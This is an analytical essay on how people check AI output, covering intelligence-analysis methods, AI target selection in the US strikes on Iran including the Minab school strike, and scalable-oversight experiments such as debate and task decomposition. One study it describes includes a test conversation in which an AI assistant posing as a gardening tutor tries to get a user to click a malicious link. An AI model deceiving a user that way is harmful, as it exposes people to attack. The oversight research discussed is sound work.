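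Experiments give little support to the analysis of competing hypotheses. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the technique on a problem where the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Analysts who had learned the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

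In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), the analysts who used the technique were better at assessing which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the other analysts. An earlier experiment by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that the technique reduced confirmation bias only among people who had not worked as intelligence analysts.

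Combining separate judgments worked much better. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave three rival explanations 60%, 40% and 30%, a total of 130%, the closest set that adds up to 100% is 50%, 30% and 20%. The researchers then combined the analysts' adjusted figures. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61%.

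This takes only a few minutes of arithmetic, so it would suit a group with little time. But it won't remove a mistake that all four analysts took from the same AI summary.

The other technique is devil's advocacy, which Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested with 120 business students working in groups on a strategy problem. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less willing to keep working together. Groups that argued with a GPT-3.5 devil's advocate had similar complaints.

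Real disagreement may work better than assigning someone to disagree. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups facing someone who sincerely held a minority view produced more and better ideas than groups facing any of three kinds of devil's advocate.

None of these experiments included an AI or compared short deadlines with long ones. They tested how people reason about the evidence they were given, but an analyst who fills in a table using an AI's summary may be reasoning carefully from a summary that misstates the document.

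### Checking an AI summary against its sources

The two directives don't mention language models. Pangea Research points to a newer standard, ICS 206-01, for how analysts should document their use of an AI tool. The standard covers public and commercially available information, and the agencies first issued it in 2017 and revised it in 2024. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, an ODNI official described the revision as the first of several updates the guidance would need.

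Recording that an analyst used AI helps a reviewer decide where to look, but doesn't show whether the answer is right. The older sourcing rules are more useful for checking that. If an AI summarises five reports, the reports are the most original sources, and an endnote that cites only the summary would not meet ODNI's standard. Somebody therefore has to find the passage in the reports that supports each claim.

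The rules leave the checking of original sources mainly to the analyst. Directive 203 makes the head of each agency responsible for ensuring that its products meet the standards, but neither directive requires a second person to open the original sources before publication. A supervisor could approve a well-written AI summary after reading only the summary.

The directives suggest several things to compare between an AI summary and its sources, including certainty and the age of the information. A report may say that a factory "probably" closed while the summary says that it closed. Directive 206 calls for a note when a source's information is much older than the source itself, because a new report can repeat an old observation. An AI summary has its own date too, so an observation from 2019 could reach a reader in a document dated this morning.

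Analysts should also check whether the sources are independent. Directive 206 strongly encourages a short statement of which sources meaningfully support each other and which conflict. An AI might cite five reports for a claim when four of them repeat the first, and an analyst who opened only one of the five would not discover this.

Directive 203 also requires analysts to use all the relevant information available and to identify important gaps, so somebody has to search beyond the AI's list. Under the sourcing rules, an agency that cites a conversation with no permanent record, such as a chat, generally has to keep the transcript for at least a year. ODNI wrote that rule with human conversations in mind, but keeping an analyst's exchange with an AI would let a reviewer see which documents the analyst provided.

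### From target list to strike decision

Palantir's Maven Smart System is software that combines intelligence and helps military staff manage operations. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the system helped the US and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* instead reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

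The number of targets an AI suggested does not show how many of them people rejected. If the AI suggested 1,000 targets and commanders struck nearly all of them, the suggestions might have been good or the review might have been weak. If it suggested 5,000 and commanders struck 1,000, people must have ruled out most of them for some reason. The public figures do not show which case is closer to the truth.

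The Decoder also describes the human part of the process, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Military staff develop targets from an official database, and commanders decide whether to strike. Commanders have to distinguish military sites from civilian ones. They can also ask for *target vetting*, a separate, optional check of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.

The US admiral quoted by Newswav said that humans would always make the final decision, and that AI could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds. Both statements can be true even if the human barely checks the AI's output. Giving someone the final decision makes that person responsible for it, but does not determine what evidence they see or how long they have to decide.

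### One target every 86 seconds

Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means striking one every 86 seconds on average. If *n* teams had split the review of those targets equally and worked for the full 24 hours, they could have spent about 86 × *n* seconds on each.

| Teams working at any time | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours |

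If two teams had separately reviewed every target, these times would be half as long.

However, the rate does not show how long anyone reviewed a target, because the military may have prepared many of them before the war. Suppose each target needed a two-hour review by one team, or 2,000 team-hours in all. Finishing in one day would take about 83 teams working around the clock, but three could finish in a month. Either way, the number of strikes on the first day would be the same.

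The slower pace later in the war fits a list prepared in advance, though it doesn't prove there was one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes, which is roughly a third of the first day's rate.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that reviewers had extremely little time to check that targets were legitimate, but he gave no figures. To know how rushed the reviews were, an outsider would need records of when reviewers opened and approved each target file and what they looked at.

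Even a long review may be out of date by the time of a strike. If a team spent two hours on a site a year before the war, somebody would still need to confirm that nothing had changed. That second check could be quick, but it would have to be done in the busy period just before the strike.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. The school shared a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards used, and Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful military target.

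The evidence that the US was responsible is strong. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile strike next to the school. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but US officials later told several news organisations that the missile was American. Israel said it had no role, and two Israeli officials quoted in a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military.

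The explanation of how it happened relies much more on unnamed sources, who say the US still had the building on record as a naval facility. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry.

| Step | What reports say about the school |
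|---|---|
| Describing the site | The target database still listed a naval facility |
| Noticing the change | An analyst recorded it in 2019, in a separate tool |
| Proposing the target with Maven | The AI's part, if any, is not public |
| Vetting the intelligence | Whether anyone asked for this is unclear |
| Deciding to strike | The information about the change did not reach commanders |

If this account is right, someone did the crucial check correctly almost seven years before the strike. The later reviews only appeared to add independent checks. Several people can review a database entry, but if they all compare the site with the same outdated record, none of them has verified it. The students choosing a pilot had similar trouble pooling what they knew.

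Lack of time cannot explain why the entry stayed wrong for years. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement is years late. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the work. Time pressure may have affected the last chance to catch the error, just before the strike.

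The optional vetting step was probably that chance. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a new campaign. But if vetting did take place, it missed a school that had been there for years. A command that skipped the check needs a rule requiring it, while one that carried it out needs to give its checkers better evidence.

Some experts hope that software will help by comparing the military's records with public sources, such as online maps, and sending mismatches to a person. This form of triage would miss a site that the public maps also had wrong, and people would still need enough time to investigate the mismatches it found.

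### What officials and the companies say about AI

Early reports played down the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to have caused the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The same month, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former military officials and others who blamed people.

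By September the account had changed. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review spoke of a series of preventable failures, including over-reliance on AI. O'Connor adds that press reports citing US officials mention ignored warnings.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict. An AI may have had nothing to do with the wrong entry, and people may still have trusted what the system showed them instead of looking for other evidence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI carried old, faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. That is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison with how the same staff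 would have checked the target without AI.

Targeting mistakes also happen without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another US strike in 2021 that killed ten civilians. These cases don't show whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Even if that is correct, people may have relied too much on the software, because it can work as designed and still display a wrong record. In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's new focus on protecting civilians.

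Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon would not confirm or deny to Futurism that AI was involved.

Older figures suggest that Maven's output needed checking. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures describe an earlier version recognising objects in images, so they don't show how often the system used in Iran would have mistaken a school for a naval building.

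### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. In April, the investigators gave their findings to Central Command, which ran the US campaign. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the delay since then was because investigators needed to look further into failures that went back years.

In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

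Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, he argued, a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

To measure how often such assumptions are wrong, reviewers would need to compare a random sample of target records with recent, independent evidence. If they checked 300 records and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records were wrong. That would still allow up to about 130 errors among 13,000 targets.

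## Oversight designs that rely on human checkers

AI developers use human judgments to train models as well as test them. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a sound answer from a convincing wrong one, training can reward the wrong one. Developers can use another AI as the rater, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that machine ratings can be brittle, while human ratings are expensive.

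Designs for scalable oversight try to get reliable judgments from people who could not assess the work unaided. Many are meant for a single judge with little time. For instance, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of an argument between two AIs a single judge has to read. But a developer who needs thousands of judgments has to employ many judges and decide who checks what, who checks twice and who settles disagreements.

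Researchers test these designs on questions with known answers, so they can tell whether the judges were right, and recruit judges who lack the relevant knowledge. The results may not hold for AI that is far better than any expert.

All the designs below involve an AI that can be wrong. Only one of the main experiments had people discuss their answers in groups. Two set a time limit for each item, but neither compared a short limit with a long one.

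### Splitting a question into parts

A hard question may become checkable if someone breaks it into easier ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with showing people the AI's best guesses. The questions covered science, general facts, long documents, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Online fact-checkers answered them individually. The fact-checkers saw a red border after ten minutes on a question, but could continue working on it.

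The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the main test questions, while a majority vote of unaided people was right on 49.9%. The researchers therefore tried the two kinds of help only on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. In the other, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was low, and GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

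The table gives the accuracy of individual answers on 122 of these low-confidence questions.

| Help from the AI | Questions the AI got right (46) | Questions the AI got wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Its top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, and people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. That is plausible, but their confidence intervals imply that the difference between the two gains could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

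People who worked on subtasks did not show the same lopsided pattern, and the researchers take this as a sign of less over-reliance. But subtasks did not significantly improve accuracy on either set of questions, so there was no gain that could have been larger on one set than the other. The researchers also suggest that these participants relied less on the AI because they did not see its answers, yet they describe an interface that displayed the AI's answer beside each subtask.

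Splitting questions into subtasks helped with some types of questions, including those that required several separate facts. For example, to find out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, a person can look up the year and then the winner. On 20 questions that tested factual searching, majority accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. On 16 questions about long stories, it rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people had to answer almost none of the subtasks, and the AI alone did equally well.

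The method produced no correct judgments on 17 conversations where the question was whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Unaided majorities judged nine of them correctly, and GPT-5-mini alone judged 14 correctly. In one conversation, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

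A similar loss could occur when people check the four analysts' finding that a company lost customers because it raised its prices. One person could confirm the date of the price rise and another the number of customers who left, while nobody checked whether the price rise caused them to leave. Someone has to keep track of the original question and check that the separate results answer it.

Xu and colleagues also tested a form of triage that sent questions to people only when the AI's confidence was low. It was only 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone, whereas always picking the right answer when either the people or the AI had it would have added 8.9 points. People were right and the AI wrong on 85 questions, but the system sent only nine of those to people. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

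### Asking each expert about one field

Some questions are hard because they cross several fields. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose a way to measure an AI's accuracy from answers like this.

Each question has a fixed list of possible answers, and one expert is responsible for each answer. The organiser sends the question to a randomly chosen expert, who only has to say whether the answer belongs to their field, not solve the whole problem. A yes confirms the answer that expert is responsible for, and a no rules it out.

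Suppose a question has four options, one of which has been ruled out, and the AI is right 70% of the time. When it is wrong, there is a one in three chance that it chose the ruled-out option, so it will choose that option in 10% of cases. Yin and colleagues reverse this calculation to estimate the AI's accuracy. If there are *K* options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share *q* of cases, its estimated accuracy is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2). Here that is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

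Ruling out one option gives less information than confirming the right one, so the method needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels to match the precision of ordinary labels, where *A* is the AI's accuracy. That is about four times as many in the example above, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time.

The researchers tested something close to that harder case by having an AI assign Japanese company reports to 16 industries. On a small set of reports, labels that ruled out options gave an estimated accuracy of 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels. The estimates were much closer on a large set of medical abstracts, at 68.8% and 70.4%. Combining both kinds of label gave steadier results than using either alone.

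No experts took part in these tests. The researchers generated the experts' answers from answer keys, so those answers were never wrong. Real experts would make mistakes, and some would matter more than others. With four options, three quarters of the questions go to someone from the wrong field. If those experts wrongly claimed 5% of those questions, about 13% of the "confirmed" answers would be wrong, even if experts never missed a question in their own field.

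The method estimates how often an AI is right, which could help a developer compare two models, but it doesn't identify all the wrong answers. The four analysts would gain little from learning that 90% of their findings were correct, because they need to know which four findings to remove. They would also want to send the accounts to the accountant, but the formula depends on choosing experts at random.

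Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit open-ended problems that can't be turned into a list of options. The formula also assumes that exactly one option is right, so it would not fit a patient whose illness involves both the heart and the kidneys.

### Two AIs arguing before a judge

In a debate, two AIs defend different answers and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this design in 2018, reasoning that a judge who could not find a flaw alone may recognise it when an opponent points it out.

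Early experiments mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing a single person argue for one answer. With AI debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, no clear difference. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models did help human judges. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges and found that, when the debaters had no hidden text, debate gave no consistent advantage over having the judge answer directly.

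Newer experiments have examined judges' prior beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% accuracy with debate. AI judges imitating people with various backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known facts about science and technology. One question was whether the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and then lost interest. Some participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong.

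| Procedure | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then group discussion | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, three votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate significantly improved individual judges' accuracy. Hearing from one AI did not, though it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. But the debate judges had more room to improve, because their accuracy started below 50%. With 92 debate judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing.

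Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so the members never met. In the three experiments these people took part in, about 59% of individuals were correct after reading the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 63% by majority vote, almost exactly what the voting groups achieved. The gain of about four percentage points took three people's time, which they could have spent judging three different debates.

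Discussion did not improve accuracy. After reading the debate, groups of two to four people exchanged messages for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. They probably had little to tell each other, because they had all read the same 600 words or so. In the pilot-selection experiment, by contrast, team members had different facts.

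Judges' confidence before any discussion was more useful. Those who gave a confidence of at least 85 after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. A developer could accept their verdicts and check the rest more closely, though one in four accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how debate could save a judge's time in theory. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge needs about 20 bits (binary digits) to find the disputed step and three more to check it. Doubling the calculation's length adds only one bit.

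This result assumes that an honest debater always finds the error and that the judge never misjudges the disputed step. A human judge might misjudge it, and if that happened 10% of the time, the verdict would be wrong equally often. A majority vote of three independent judges on the same step would reduce the error rate to 2.8%. Adding judges takes fairly little extra time because each one has little to read.

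The question also has to break into steps that a judge can settle. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the best earlier protocol works only when a problem divides into parts stably enough that, roughly, small errors in the parts don't overturn the final answer. Whether an intelligence source is trustworthy may not reduce to a single step that anyone can look up.

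A stronger AI may also make a false answer sound better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate worked best for a given gap in ability. All four worked less well as the supervised AI became stronger.

### Calling a second person when the first disagrees with the AI

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest of the four designs. A person and an AI answer the same question independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but the second person works only on disputed cases.

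In this invented example, each person is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%. In the first column, all errors are independent. In the second, the first person and the AI are both wrong in 10% of cases, perhaps because they relied on the same misleading document.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | 68% | 75% |
| They disagree | 29% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 10% |
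| Final accuracy | 91.2% | 87% |
| Human checks per case | 1.29 | 1.15 |

If errors are independent, the second person settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, which adds 23.2 points to the 68% that both got right. If errors are shared, the procedure needs fewer checks but is only two points more accurate than the AI alone. A team that saw few disagreements might think the AI was doing well, even though its members were making the same mistakes as the AI.

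The example also assumes that disputed cases are no harder than others, but Berger and colleagues' results suggest that they are harder. They tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. Their figures imply that the second person was right on only about 62% of disputed cases. At that rate, final accuracy in the first column would be 86%, barely above the AI's 85%.

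The procedure was still more accurate than giving people the AI's advice directly, in all ten datasets and by an average of 4.45 points. People who received advice were reluctant to change their minds. When the AI was right and they had first disagreed with it, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. A second person who had not seen the AI's answer agreed with it in 71% of such cases.

But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. People who had rightly disagreed with the AI kept their answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person sided with them in only 47% of cases. The gains still outweighed the losses because the AI was right 77% of the time overall. Based on Berger and colleagues' averages, they would do so whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. A developer looking for rare but serious errors might still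 prefer to give people advice, even though that was less accurate overall.

These comparisons are not quite fair to AI advice, because the procedure uses more human work. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and each disagreement required another judgment. The people who received AI advice got no equivalent extra time. The researchers also simulated the procedure by pairing judgments that people had already made alone. In practice, the second person would know there was a disagreement, which might make them more careful.

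The procedure's accuracy depends heavily on the second person. When the first person was among the least accurate third, the procedure was 17 points more accurate than giving that person advice if the second person was highly accurate, but one point less accurate if the second person was also from the least accurate third. An organisation could therefore reserve its best experts for disputed cases, as some hospitals do with senior radiologists.

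The four analysts would first have to turn each finding into a question that someone could answer from the sources without seeing the AI's conclusion. If each answer took six minutes and they disagreed with the AI 29% of the time, they could check 31 of the forty findings in their 240 minutes, leaving nine unchecked. If a person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, nobody would check that finding again.

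### A test on court files

A court in Los Angeles faces a similar shortage of checkers. If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit over an unpaid debt, the court can issue a *default judgment* in favour of the person suing. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so court staff usually have to find any errors themselves.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that staff spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Files in the sample averaged 55 pages. In an audit of 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

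The researchers built an assistant that indicates whether a case meets each requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the file. They had 66 law students review real cases individually, half the reviews with the assistant and half without. Students had up to ten minutes per case. When time ran out, the website marked any requirement the student had not finished checking as satisfied.

Each group completed 204 reviews, which contained 89 defects. The counts in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the reported rates. The wrong rejections count only the five requirements that had defects.

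| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Defects caught | 67 | 75 |
| Valid requirements wrongly rejected | 128 | 70 |
| Seconds per requirement | 49 | 37 |

Accuracy improved by 5.3 percentage points (6.0% in relative terms) and reviews were 25.9% faster, and both differences were statistically significant. Most of the accuracy gain came from students raising fewer false alarms. They also caught about eight more defects, six of which were cases where the amount requested did not match the original complaint. The assistant did not help them catch more defects for two of the other requirements.

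Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some that unaided students had avoided. The assistant alone was right on about 93% of requirements, and adding a student improved accuracy by roughly one point, a difference that could be due to chance. The quotations probably helped because a student could compare a claim with the passage behind it instead of searching the whole file. The largest time savings were on requirements that required searching many pages for a particular fact.

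The time limit probably mattered little on average. At the speeds in the table, seven requirements took just under six minutes without the assistant and a little over four with it. Court staff have less time but far more experience, so the size of the benefit could differ for them. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

That study could also compare the assistant's advice with Berger and colleagues' procedure. If a reviewer is right on 88% of requirements, the assistant is right on 93%, and their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 17%. A second reviewer who was right on 88% of those disagreements would bring overall accuracy to 97%. A second reviewer who was right on only 62%, as in Berger and colleagues' data, would bring it to 93%, slightly below the 94% that students reached with advice. For a fair comparison, both approaches would need the same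 total staff time.
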